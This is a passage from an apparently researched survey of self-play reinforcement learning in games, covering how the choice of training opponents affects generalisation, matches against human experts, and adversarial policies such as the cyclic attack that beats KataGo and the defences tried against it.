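A-plus did best against all four outsiders, yet its agents averaged 17.7th of 20 in the playoff. The comparison with recipe A is the most informative because only the choice of opponents differed. The language models scored half as much against A-plus as against A. Ananda Kumar suggests that agents that mostly play their own snapshots learn to beat strong players who think alike, while fixed opponents prepare them for different styles. He did not test this, for example by trying several values for the 40% minimum.

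The evidence for better generalisation is weaker than four wins out of four suggests. The random player and the rule-based bot were both in A-plus's training pool, so only the language models were truly unfamiliar. They were also weak players, with Qwen scoring exactly 50% against the random player and Gemma 66%. A-plus may therefore have learned mainly to punish poor play, which it could practise often against the weak fixed opponents in its pool. All the runs also used the same random seed, and the three A-plus agents in the playoff were snapshots from a single run.

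The results do not show a trade-off between the two kinds of strength. The playoff champion, a B-grpo agent, won all 19 of its matches and 92.2% of its games against the language models. The A-plus agents won between 92.5% and 92.8%, a statistical tie.

Alpha-Kitten also shows how common non-transitivity can be among trained agents. In 15% of the three-agent groups from the top 20 of the larger tournament, the first agent beat the second, the second beat the third, and the third beat the first. Deciding every match by coin flip would give an expected share of 25%. Luck is unlikely to explain all of these cycles, because the lower-rated agent won by a clear margin in 26 of the 190 pairs. It could explain some, since the weaker of two closely matched agents can come out ahead over 500 games.

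As a result, which agent ranked first depended on how the tournament was scored. One agent from recipe A won the largest share of games in the 50-agent tournament but came eighth by number of opponents beaten. Its win rate ranged from 37% against its hardest opponent to 76% against its easiest, while the eventual champion's ranged from 49% to 70%.

### When the current policy is the best opponent

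Patwa (2026), in *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2*, found no benefit from a wider pool. Big 2 is a four-player card game won by the first player to get rid of all their cards. Patwa trained agents against their current policy, against a mixture of the current policy and up to 20 saved versions, or against a rule-based player called Smart. Patwa then tested them over 1,000 games against three copies of a rule-based or random player, so an agent as good as its opponents would win 25%. The table gives win rates for two learning algorithms, PPO and Monte Carlo Q, which learns to predict the final score that follows each action.

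| Algorithm and training opponents | Against Random | Against Greedy | Against Smart |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, current policy | 90.1% | 64.8% | 43.5% |
| PPO, saved versions | 88.7% | 61.6% | 40.6% |
| PPO, Smart only | 83.9% | 55.4% | 37.8% |
| Monte Carlo Q, current policy | 80.5% | 50.2% | 32.5% |
| Monte Carlo Q, saved versions | 75.4% | 44.1% | 28.8% |
| Monte Carlo Q, Smart only | 77.9% | 46.7% | 29.9% |

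The current policy was the best training opponent in every column. Agents trained against it even did better against Smart than agents trained against Smart itself. This should not happen with unlimited training, because an agent that only plays Smart could eventually learn a best response to it. Patwa attributes the result to Smart always making the same choice in the same situation, which leads games through a narrow range of positions, so the agent explores too little. Saved versions repeat mistakes that the agent already knows how to punish, which uses up part of a short training run. Patwa expects they might be more useful in longer training.

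Another possible explanation, which Patwa does not discuss, is that ordinary self-play produced more training examples. When the current policy plays all four seats, the agent learns from all four players' decisions. Against Smart, it learns only from its own seat, and against saved versions only from the seats that the current policy controls. The number of games was the same in each case, so ordinary self-play could provide up to four times as many examples. The differences are also fairly small. With 1,000 games, each win rate has a margin of error of about three percentage points, and each result comes from a single training run.

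Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgilePE*, trained a pursuer drone to keep another drone in view and an evader drone to stay out of view. They compared training against the latest opponent, against past opponents sampled uniformly, and against opponents sampled to favour those the learner often lost to. Each role received the same number of training examples under every method, which avoids the problem of unequal data. Across two training runs per method, training against the latest opponent again gave the best average result for both roles, this time when tested against groups of other trained drones.

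Even so, these drones forgot some of what they had learned. A fixed, scripted pursuer had the evader in view 9.5% of the time at the start of self-play, 4.0% after 2,000 updates and 12.3% at the end, so the evader finished worse than it began. The pursuers also got worse against an evader frozen after 10,000 updates. In two runs, they kept it in view 73% and 71% of the time at that point, but only 54% and 43% by the end of training. The final pursuers kept their current training opponents in view 91% and 79% of the time, so even the best of several training methods can overfit.

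### The same agent in two Minecraft games

Schipper, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PillagerBench*, found that self-play had opposite effects on the same agent in two games. Their system, TactiCrafter, uses a language model to control a team of two players in Minecraft. It writes down tactics, facts about how the game works and guesses about the opponent's strategy, and updates these notes after each two-minute game without changing the model's weights.

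In Mushroom War, teams harvest mushrooms in their own area and can sabotage the other team's supply. In Dash & Dine, teams share farms, choose which foods to make and can destroy crops their opponents need. TactiCrafter played 20 games against a copy of itself, with regular tests against rule-based teams. In Mushroom War, its average margin improved from −8 points to −1.8 after 15 games. In Dash & Dine, its average margin fell from +3 to −5.2 after 20 games.

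Schipper and colleagues attribute the difference to how much the opponent matters in each game. Better harvesting helps against almost anyone in Mushroom War, whereas good choices in Dash & Dine depend on what the other team is growing and destroying. A separate test partly supports this explanation. TactiCrafter played five games against one rule-based team, then a sixth against either the same team or a different one. In Dash & Dine, it won 60% of the time against the same team and 44% against a different one. In Mushroom War, it won 33% of the time in both cases. But its points margin was lower against a different team in both games, by about 4 points in Mushroom War and 5 in Dash & Dine, so specialising in one opponent hurt its performance against another even in Mushroom War.

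Schipper and colleagues suggest erasing the notes about the opponent before a new match and keeping the facts about the game. The two are hard to separate in a neural network, because its weights store both together.

### What could explain the conflicting results

Alpha-Kitten and the Big 2 experiment compared different kinds of opponent pool. All of Alpha-Kitten's recipes used past snapshots, and A-plus differed from A in how often it met a varied group of fixed opponents. In Big 2, the wider pool contained only the agent's own past versions, and the fixed-opponent condition used one opponent and no self-play. Outside opponents may therefore help as part of a mixture, while old copies may add little and a single fixed opponent may be too narrow.

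The length of training may also matter. An agent that is improving quickly gains little from opponents it has already outgrown. Later in training, it has more time to specialise and forget. The results from Singh and Tang and colleagues fit this pattern, since performance against a fixed opponent improved and then declined within the same run. Big 2 agents played 320,000 training games, about a quarter as many as Alpha-Kitten's agents played after copying their teachers. Because the games differ, these counts alone do not show which agents were closer to the point where specialisation begins.

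Finally, whether a wider opponent pool appears to help depends on the test opponents. In Alpha-Kitten, agents given extra games against fixed opponents did worse in the playoff but better against outsiders. Patwa tested only against simple players and did not have the differently trained agents play each other, so the Big 2 agents could show a similar split. A fairer comparison would give every agent the same number of training examples, vary the share of outside opponents, and test at several points in training against strong opponents that none of the agents had met.

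## Matches against human experts

A match against human experts tests an agent on new opponents who learned the game differently, mostly by studying other people's games. Human players can also adapt, and some look for the agent's weaknesses.

The drawback is the small number of games. A professional might play five or twenty, while a comparison between programs can run to thousands. If an agent wins n games in a row, its true loss rate could still, at the 95% confidence level, be as high as

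1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If an agent wins every game against a human, the upper 95% confidence limit on its chance of losing a game is 26% after ten games and 3% after a hundred. This calculation assumes that the games are alike, which is false if the human is learning from them. It therefore helps to know how many games the human played against the same version of the agent, and whether they had time to study it.

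### OpenAI Five and AlphaStar

In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning Dota 2 world champions, 2–0. OpenAI then let the public play against it for several days and reported that it won 99.4% of 7,257 competitive games. The 42 losses came against 29 teams, so some teams beat it more than once. Since it lost only about one game in 173, these repeated wins were probably not luck. Either these teams were much stronger than average, or they had found a winning method and reused it.

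These games used a restricted version of Dota 2 in which both sides chose from 17 heroes, the characters that players control, while the full game had more than a hundred. OpenAI Five used no human games in training, but it had more help than pure self-play provides. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* points out that it received frequent hand-designed rewards in addition to the reward for winning.

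AlphaStar first learned by imitating human replays, and it still depended on human data after that because its later training penalised it for departing from the imitated policy.

In December 2018, AlphaStar won all ten of its games against two StarCraft professionals, Dario Wünsch and Grzegorz Komincz. However, DeepMind used a different agent from the league in each game, so neither player could use what he had learned about an agent in a rematch against it. In a live game the next month, Komincz beat a newer version that had to move its view around the map as a human does. During that game, he found that AlphaStar pulled its main army back to defend each time he threatened its base with a few units carried by air, and he exploited this by repeating the threat.

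DeepMind later entered AlphaStar in the public rankings, with limits on how fast it could act. It reached Grandmaster, the top league, and was rated above 99.8% of ranked players. It played anonymously, so opponents could not change their behaviour in response to facing a machine, but they also could not prepare for it.

### Ataraxos

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the opponent's flag. A piece's rank stays hidden until the piece fights. There are more than 10³³ ways to arrange one side's pieces, and a good player has to bluff as well as guess the ranks of the opponent's pieces.

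Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues trained a Stratego agent called Ataraxos for a few thousand dollars (*Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search*, 2025). Earlier efforts had cost millions without matching the best human players. Ataraxos learned by magnetic mirror descent, the policy gradient method described earlier, which discourages predictable play.

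Ataraxos also searches before it moves. Chess and Go programs look ahead from a position they can see completely, but in Stratego the opponent's ranks are hidden. A Stratego player has to consider many possible arrangements and judge how likely each is from the opponent's earlier moves, some of which may have been bluffs. Sokota and colleagues developed a general search method for games with hidden information. The match results reflect both the trained network and this search.

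The agent played Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion who had been ranked first for more than 600 weeks. According to AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*, it won 15 of the 20 games, lost 1 and drew 4. Counting a draw as half a win, it scored 85%, which corresponds to a lead of about 300 Elo points. If the two had been equally strong, the agent would have had about a 1 in 3,900 chance of winning at least 15 of the 16 decisive games. Max Roelofs, three times runner-up in the world championship, says that margins between top players are normally very thin because the game forces them to take risks.

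Ataraxos played the same strategy throughout the series. Niemeijer knew it would not adapt, so he could look for weaknesses and exploit them in later games. Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion, considered this a large handicap for the agent. In theory, it is no handicap for an agent that plays an equilibrium strategy, because the minimax guarantee holds even against an opponent who knows the strategy.

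Niemeijer won only one game, and he would probably have won several if he had found a reliable weakness. This is good evidence that Ataraxos has no weakness that a world champion can easily find and exploit within 20 games, but weaker evidence about flaws that take longer to find. Niemeijer was also trying to win, so he had reason to avoid odd experiments that would probably lose him games.

### The Generals.io agent

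Generals.io is an online strategy game played on a grid of up to 23×23 squares. Each player starts from a base called the general, takes over territory to build an army, and wins by capturing the other general. Players see only their own squares and the ones next to them. Each turn lasts half a second, and both sides move at the same time.

The 2026 agent learned through the simplest form of self-play. It started from random weights and always played against its own current policy, and its reward depended only on whether it won or lost. Players that move at random almost never find the opponent's general on a full-size map, so training began with the generals 2 to 6 steps apart and widened the gap in stages to between 17 and 28 steps. Training took seven days on four GPUs.

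For real games, the developers used a running average of the network's weights over roughly the last thousand updates. After the early part of training, the average was 65 Elo points stronger than the latest weights in direct matches. The developers suggest that it retains responses to opponents that the current policy no longer meets, much as fictitious play uses a best response to the average of past strategies. But averaging weights is not the same as averaging behaviour, and matches between the two versions do not show how well either plays against unfamiliar opponents.

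The agent then played on the game's public ladder for two months with fixed weights. It ranked first in all ten weekly standings and won 82.5% of its 1,147 rated games. The table shows its results against humans. The last two rows cover all known accounts of the two strongest players, so they overlap with the rows above, and they include a few games played after the two months.

| Human opponents | Games | Agent's win rate |
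|---|---|---|
| Rated below 80 | 346 | 88.4% |
| Rated 80–89 | 235 | 84.3% |
| Rated 90–99 | 330 | 79.7% |
| Rated 100 or more | 158 | 69.6% |
| shimatetsu | 50 | 64.0% |
| Mithraaaa | 256 | 73.8% |

This is strong evidence of transfer to new opponents, because the agent faced many different players and had never trained on human games. It still lost about one game in nine to players rated below 80. A player in Generals.io can find the enemy general by luck when searching the map, so these defeats do not necessarily point to a flaw.

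The games against Mithraaaa, whom the community regards as the best player ever, are more informative about hidden weaknesses. They made up almost a quarter of the agent's games against humans. Straka (2026) writes in *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning* that Mithraaaa knew the opponent was a bot, and the site publishes replays of all games. Mithraaaa therefore had time to study a fixed opponent and still lost about three games in four.

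In an earlier count by Straka, the agent won 74.8% of its games against Mithraaaa and 69.2% against shimatetsu, slightly more than in the later totals. The two players may have improved with practice, but the counts do not cover exactly the same games, and the differences are small enough to be chance.

Straka trained an earlier version of the agent to imitate strong players, which put it in about the top 150 on the ladder, and then improved it through self-play. It always settled on an extremely aggressive style, concentrating on gathering an army and attacking. This took it into the top 100, but human players who defended well and built a lasting advantage could beat it. Self-play had not corrected this weakness because the agent trained against copies of itself that also attacked.

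Straka made the agent less aggressive by rewarding it for having more land, troops and castles than its opponent, and by training it against a small pool of past versions. The agent then reached the top 25 but won only about 10% of its games against the best humans. The 2026 agent needed neither change. Straka credits a simulator that ran roughly 10,000 times faster and let the agent learn from far more games. The new agent also had a different network and did not start from human play, so the extra games may not be the only reason.

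### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, won a three-game series against KataGo 2–1 in July 2026. Shin placed two stones on the board before KataGo made its first move, an important condition that some headlines left out, such as PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*.

Shin had a two-stone handicap in every game, although 이데일리's *두 점 먼저 놓고도 못 넘은 AI의 벽…신진서, 카타고에 불계패* (2026) describes the series as one in which the handicap changes with the results. That article reports that he resigned the first game despite his two stones. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), on the second game, and 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), on the third, also give him two stones.

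Shin chose the handicap himself. *2점 깔고 도전합니다”... 신진서 9단이 ‘3억+제네시스’ 걸고 AI 카타고와 벌이는 세기의 대결* (이, 2026) quotes him as saying that beating current programs on even terms is impossible. He expected to be the favourite with three stones and thought two would give him a chance.

The time limits also favoured Shin. He had five hours a game, then 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had to play each move within 20 seconds and could not calculate during his turns. These limits probably mattered less than the handicap stones, because KataGo needs only a modest search to outplay the best humans.

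羊城晚报 values two stones at about 17 points, and 观察者网 puts Shin's starting lead in the third game at 18.5 points and his chance of winning at 99%. However, KataGo had won the first game from the same kind of start and had an overwhelming record in earlier two-stone games against professionals. The 99% presumably came from a Go program. Programs trained by self-play learn to predict results between players of their own strength, so they can greatly underestimate their chances against a human.

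After losing the first game, Shin tried to protect his lead. He had spent more than a month preparing his strategy for the second game, according to *알파고 이후 10년, 다시 만나는 인공지능과 인간* (정, 2026). He opened with a long sequence known as the "flying dagger", which settles a large part of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up. He came under heavy pressure in the middle of the game and at one point thought he was losing, but won by 4.5 points. In the third game, KataGo opened differently. Shin again avoided complicated fights, gained territory by attacking from move 80, and won by 11.5 points.

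Shin's opening strategy shows that a human can protect a large lead against KataGo by simplifying the game, but not that he found a blind spot. If the handicap was worth 17 to 18.5 points, KataGo still outscored him by 12.5 to 14 points in the second game and by 5.5 to 7 in the third. These figures are rough, because a player who is ahead often gives up a few points for safety.

*The World’s Most AI-Like Go Player Just Beat AI*, a post on the blog Live in the Future, quotes Shin as saying that KataGo will not take low-probability gambits even when it is behind. This may be a real limitation, and it would be consistent with self-play training, because a trap that KataGo's own copy would see through gains nothing in training, even if a human might fall for it. KataGo may therefore miss chances to catch up in handicap games, although this would not help Shin in an even game.

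### Why winning does not rule out weaknesses

A match record supports an estimate of how an agent will do against similar players, under the same rules and time limits. Strong results against humans also show that the agent has learned more than how to beat its own copies. How badly the agent could do against the worst possible opponent is a separate question. For a human opponent y, the earlier bound on an agent's score rearranges to

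e(x) ≥ v − u(x, y)

A match result gives a minimum for the agent's exploitability but no maximum. With +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, Ataraxos averaged 0.7 against Niemeijer. The value of Stratego is 0 if the players share any advantage of moving first equally, so this result shows only that exploitability is at least −0.7, which was already known because exploitability cannot be negative. If Niemeijer had averaged 0.2 a game over a long series, he would have shown that the agent's exploitability was at least about 0.2.

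By the same formula, Shin's wins do not reveal a flaw in KataGo. With perfect play, the side given a two-stone handicap almost certainly wins, so v is about −1 for KataGo. KataGo averaged −1/3 over the three games, better than it could have expected against a perfect opponent.

Finding an upper limit on exploitability requires an opponent that comes close to a best response, and human experts are poorly placed to provide one in a match. They play few games, care about winning each one, and tend to try moves that work against people. Even Mithraaaa's 256 games are few compared with the number a program can play in training, where losing doesn't matter and strange strategies are worth trying. Shin could study KataGo as much as he liked because anyone can download it, but he used his preparation to protect a lead. *Analysing KataGo* (2024) notes that programs trained to beat KataGo have won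 more than 97% of their games against it, even when it used some search. Human amateurs have since beaten strong Go programs with a similar attack.

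## Adversaries trained to find weaknesses: the case of Go

An adversarial policy is an agent trained only to beat one fixed agent, called the victim, so it doesn't need to play well against anyone else. Adversarial policies have beaten Go programs that no human can beat by ordinary play, even after developers tried to fix the programs.

### Training against a frozen victim

In 2020, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained adversaries against agents that had learned by self-play to control simulated humanoid robots in two-player contests. The adversaries could often win just by provoking small changes in these agents' actions. However, the agents were below human level, so more capable ones might not have had the same weakness.

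In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang, Gleave and others trained an adversary to beat KataGo. Their method resembles AlphaZero's training, but the adversary plays against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself. It trains only on its own moves, because the aim is to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it.

In self-play, an agent's look-ahead search can predict the opponent's replies with the agent's own network, because the opponent is a copy. The adversary's search instead runs KataGo's network at each position where it is KataGo's turn. The adversary can therefore run KataGo's network on any position, but it has no access to the weights.

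An adversary with random weights would lose every game to the full KataGo, so it trains first against an early, weak version of KataGo. Once the adversary wins often enough, it moves on to a later version. After it reaches the strongest network, KataGo's search increases from one visit a move up to 131,072.

In self-play, a trick soon stops working because the agent's opponent, a copy of itself, learns to counter it. An adversary trained against a frozen victim can keep refining a single trick and neglect the rest of the game, because the victim doesn't adapt. The adversary's network can also be small. To evaluate a position, Wang and colleagues' adversary needed about a fiftieth of the computation that KataGo did.

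A program might beat KataGo by being better at Go rather than by exploiting a particular weakness. The amount of training it needed helps to distinguish these cases. Repeating KataGo's whole training would produce a program that wins about half its games against KataGo, so an adversary that wins most of its games against KataGo after a small fraction of that training has probably found a weakness. If the adversary also loses to players whom KataGo beats easily, that is further evidence, because it shows that the results are non-transitive.

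### From a passing trick to the cyclic attack

Training the first adversary took only 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo, and the adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo's network without search. It took a small corner of the board and scattered stones through KataGo's territory. When KataGo passed, the adversary passed too, which ended the game. Under KataGo's training rules, the scattered stones stayed on the board, so the territory around them did not count for KataGo. After its last move, KataGo's network predicted a win by 135 points on average, but it lost by 86 once the adversary passed.

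Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result. The adversary lost all 1,600 games against this patched version. However, the patch created a new weakness. In some Go standoffs, whoever plays first loses stones, and the patched program could no longer pass to avoid playing first. Another adversary learned to set up these standoffs.

A new adversary trained from scratch against the patched program found the cyclic attack. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures an enemy group by filling its last liberty.

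The attack starts with a small group of the adversary's stones that looks doomed. KataGo surrounds it with a closed ring of stones. Over many moves, the adversary encloses the ring from the outside, then fills the ring's remaining liberties and captures all of it, which usually decides the game. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside in time, as almost any human player would, but it plays elsewhere because its network rates the ring as safe.

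In one game that Wang and colleagues analysed, KataGo could still have saved its ring of stones just before move 189 with a move that even someone a few months into learning Go might have found. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of a game against the adversary, and often fell only one move before the capture.

The adversary is a new co-player, but the failure comes from the unfamiliar positions it creates. Wang and colleagues constructed a position by hand in which swapping the colours of two stones broke the ring. The swap did not change the score, the best moves or the safety of any group, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently.

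Strange play alone was not enough to beat KataGo. Wang and colleagues tested scripted players that moved at random, copied KataGo's moves in mirror image, or played around the edge of the board. These players won almost no games against the patched version of KataGo, even when it used no search.

### Results against KataGo, other programs and people

With the passing patch removed, KataGo lost all 1,000 games to the cyclic adversary when it used no search. It lost 97.3% of 1,000 games when it used 4,096 visits a move, so its exploitability at that level of search is at least about 0.95 out of a maximum of 1. The adversary also won 82% of 50 games against KataGo with a million visits and 72% of 50 games with 10 million, with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points on the last figure. Ten million visits take over an hour a move on a powerful home computer. With about 128 visits, KataGo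 already plays better than any human.

The same adversary is a poor Go player. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it twice, by 36.5 and 65.5 points. It also played more than 2,300 games on a public Go server and ranked about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. Its search still used KataGo's network to predict its human opponents' moves, which may have made it lose some games. But it also did badly against other versions of KataGo that it had not specialised in, so a better model of human play probably would not have helped much.

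Without further training, the adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These win rates are low, but even the best humans almost never beat these programs, and the adversary was again predicting its opponent's moves with a network other than the opponent's own. Timbers and colleagues used a similar method against a replica of AlphaZero and won 65% of games when the replica had 800 visits a move, so KataGo is not the only program with exploitable weaknesses.

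People can use the cyclic attack more effectively. Kellin Pelrine, a strong Go player on Wang's team, learned it by studying the adversary's games. Without computer help, he won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on the server, a version of KataGo run by someone else. He also won after giving it a nine-stone handicap, an advantage with which a professional would beat any opponent. He beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each searched with 100,000 visits a move. The project page *Adversarial policies in Go* lists Sai, Golaxy and FineArt as vulnerable too. An attacker can therefore find a weakness by running one program's network many times, then use it against programs whose networks they have never had access to.

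### Three attempts at a defence

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences by training new adversaries against the defended programs. The table shows how often the adversaries won, with 600 visits a move, as the victim's visits varied. The last column compares the computation used to train each adversary, including any earlier adversary it started from, with the computation used to train the victim. A dash means the study's summary of results gives no figure.

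| Victim | Adversary | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits | Adversary's training compute, as share of victim's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Original cyclic | – | 97% | – | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023, added positions | Cyclic | – | 47% | – | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023, added positions | Gift | 91% | – | – | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023, added positions | Cyclic | – | 65% | 27% | 13% |
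| KataGo, May 2024, added positions | Cyclic | – | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | Ninth in the series | – | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | New, from an early non-cyclic version | 81% | 4% | – | 5% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | New, from the original cyclic version | 91% | 5% | – | 9% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | – | – | 78% | 467% |

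Wang and colleagues put the computation used to train the original adversary at 14% of that used to train KataGo. The figure here is lower because Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo's training used more computation.

In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, began defending against the cyclic attack by starting about 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions he had picked out in which the attack was under way. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent as Go players found other kinds of ring of stones. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo at 32 visits. But after further training against the defended networks, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

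The same thing happened in 2024. In February, Wu added positions from the two adversaries that had beaten the December 2023 network. By May, the cyclic adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift adversary no longer won any games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained another cyclic adversary, which made larger, more elongated rings and won 75% of its games at 4,096 visits. They started from an existing adversary and used less than 1% of the computation used to train KataGo.

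In the gift attack, which does not use a ring, KataGo needlessly plays a stone that lets the adversary capture two of its stones. KataGo then needs to capture a stone in return, but the rules forbid this because it would recreate an earlier board position, so a group of the adversary's stones that had seemed dead survives. The network's input includes the moves that this rule forbids, so the mistake does not come from missing information about the rule. The attack worked only against certain networks and became much less effective above about 1,000 visits.

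Tseng and colleagues also ran nine rounds of adversarial training, alternating between training KataGo to beat the latest adversary and training the adversary to beat the improved KataGo. In each defence round, 18% of KataGo's games were against the adversary and the rest were ordinary self-play. With 256 visits, KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against each adversary. It also kept its defences against earlier adversaries, probably because games against them were still in its training data.

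The final version still lost to new adversaries, including two that had never played the intermediate versions. All of these adversaries used rings, but the rings differed in shape, size or the stones inside them. These differences hardly matter to a human, who can use the same defence against all of them. KataGo seems to have learned to handle particular kinds of ring without learning the general rule. The final version was also weaker in ordinary games, where the undefended KataGo beat it 66% of the time.

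Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist them. A longer series might therefore work if finding attacks took less computation. The nine rounds were also a fairly narrow test, because each adversary started from the previous one and kept using rings.

KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. A vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly. Tseng and colleagues trained one from random weights by self-play. With 65,536 visits, it was about as strong as a top human. It won two of three games against professionals but lost 78% of its games to an adversary trained against it.

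This result does not show that such attacks take little compute. Because the transformer had little training, its adversary had used more than four times as much compute in total, mostly in the original adversary's training against KataGo. The extra training against the transformer used about 73% as much compute as the transformer's own training, a much larger share than in the attacks on KataGo. Still, the original adversary won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits without having trained against it.

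Pelrine also tried to reproduce the new attacks by hand. He beat the transformer at 65,536 visits, and he beat the December 2023 KataGo at 4,096 visits on his third attempt at the elongated ring. An earlier cyclic variant took him more than 20 attempts at only 512 visits, and the gift attack worked for him only when KataGo had a single visit. Added positions may have made some attacks harder for people to carry out, but they did not make KataGo safe from them.

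### Why the programs misjudge rings

David Wu suggested that convolutional networks learn a local method for checking whether a group is safe, and that this method fails when the group forms a loop. The vision transformer was a direct test of this idea, and its losses show that the weakness can arise without convolutions. An adversary trained against the transformer also did well against a small convolutional network trained in the same way, so its attack did not depend on anything specific to transformers.

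The transformer had trouble even on small boards, where rings are shorter. On an 11×11 board, Tseng and colleagues constructed a position that Black was winning, but the transformer, with 512 visits, gave White a 79.9% chance of winning. When they changed one stone to break the ring, its estimate for White fell to 1.7%. A deeper transformer might still do better, since following a long ring takes many steps of processing.

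Architecture may also affect how serious the weakness is. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces ResTNet, a network that alternates convolutional blocks with transformer blocks, and compares it with a purely convolutional network of the same depth. Both networks played the original cyclic adversary in 30 games from each of 24 prepared openings that already contained a ring. The adversary beat the convolutional network in 70.4% of games and ResTNet in 23.9%.

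ResTNet was also a slightly better player in general, winning 60.9% of its games against a set of KataGo versions, compared with 53.6% for the convolutional network. This small advantage is unlikely to explain such a large drop in losses to the adversary. A separate test suggests that ResTNet judged rings better, because its error in predicting who would end up owning each point in these games was less than half the convolutional network's.

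This is only a partial defence, and the test was fairly easy because the adversary had trained against KataGo and could not adapt to ResTNet. The positions added to KataGo's training also worked well against old adversaries, until new training restored the attack. Ju and colleagues did not train a new adversary, so it is unclear how much of the improvement would last.

Both of their 19×19 networks learned from a million games between strong human players, without self-play. An earlier version of the work, *ResTNet* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), suggested that self-play training might reduce the losses further but did not test this. The convolutional network lost most of its games from the ring positions, which suggests that the weakness can arise without self-play.

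Another explanation is missing state coverage, meaning that these rings are so rare in training games that the network never learns to judge them. This would fit the results for both self-play and human games, if rings are rare in both. It also has some experimental support, since adding a small number of ring positions to KataGo's training stopped the original adversary. Wang and colleagues found that this training changed the network's activity most clearly in a few channels of a late layer, and that breaking a ring on the board changed activity in the same channels.

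However, missing positions can be only part of the explanation, because KataGo trained on many rings and still failed on slightly different ones. An agent that generalised as people do would need only a few examples. The coverage explanation therefore also requires that these networks generalise poorly from one kind of ring to another, which the experiments support but do not explain.

Tseng and colleagues consider self-play itself a likely cause. A copy of the agent has the same blind spots, so it neither sets the trap nor punishes the mistake, and both copies can settle on a faulty way of judging groups. This would partly explain why the positions are missing. It also fits the finding that the transformer became more vulnerable to the original adversary as its play improved. Similarly, an early version of KataGo resisted the final cyclic adversary better than later versions did. Wang and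 colleagues suggest that the early version made many unnecessary defensive moves, some of which happened to save the ring. Stronger versions may have learned to avoid such moves.

None of these studies directly tested the narrow-opponents explanation. A direct test would train one Go program by ordinary self-play and another against a varied population of opponents, using the same network and amount of computation, then train new adversaries against both. The nine-round experiment added outside opponents, but only one at a time and after KataGo had finished its normal training. Tseng and colleagues suggest trying double oracle methods or the equilibrium-seeking method behind DeepNash, an earlier Stratego agent. Neither has yet been shown to defend against these attacks in Go.

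### How much more search helps

A program with unlimited search would never make a mistake. Wang and colleagues examined ten positions in which KataGo, with 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to save the game. KataGo found a correct move in two of them with 5,000 visits, in five with 50,000 and in eight with 500,000. More search therefore corrects many of the network's mistakes, and the computation required is sometimes practical.

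But adversaries can learn to set deeper traps. In a sample of games that KataGo lost with 1,600 visits, its last chance to save the ring came an average of 6.4 moves before the capture. When KataGo had 10 million visits and lost to the fully trained adversary, the average was 8.4 moves. The search has to look ahead as far as the capture to find the danger, because until then it relies on a network that rates the ring as safe. Wang and colleagues took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits and gave it a billion visits for each. It still chose a losing move in all five.

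The benefit of search also depends on the attack. Two of the adversaries trained against the nine-round version won more than 80% of games when the victim used 512 visits, but 5% or less when it used 4,096. The ninth adversary in the series had also trained against no more than 512 visits, yet it won 42% of games against a victim using 65,536. Tseng and colleagues could not predict which attacks would keep working. An adversary's failure against a high-search victim is therefore weak evidence that the victim is safe, because the next training run may find a better attack.

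The adversaries do not win by searching more than their victims. Against the nine-round version with 512 visits, one adversary did as well with 64 visits as with 600. Even with no search, the three adversaries weakest against high-search victims won between 13% and 29% of their games at that level.

### Networks released since May 2024

The newest KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024. KataGo began releasing larger and stronger networks that month, but testing them would have required changing the attack software. Training has continued since then, according to the release notes for KataGo 1.16.5.

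No one appears to have published a test of a newly trained adversary against any of these later networks. The added positions may have protected them against the known attacks, as they protected earlier networks, but Shin Jin-seo's handicap match does not show whether a new adversary could still beat them. A useful test would train new adversaries against a current network and report their win rates at several levels of search, along with the compute needed to find each attack.

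## Unfamiliar positions and changed rules within one game

KataGo reached the ring positions because an opponent steered games towards them. A tester can instead set up an unusual position directly, or change a rule, and see how well the agent plays.

State coverage is the share of a game's possible situations that an agent visited in training. In chess and Go this share is always tiny, so an agent relies on its network to apply what it learned to new positions. This can fail for two reasons. The training games may have contained nothing like the test position, in which case more varied games should help. Or the network may be unable to learn the rule that decides such positions, and more examples won't stop its mistakes. Researchers can test which reason applies by adding similar positions to the training and checking whether the agent learns to play them.

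### Chess puzzles that confused AlphaZero

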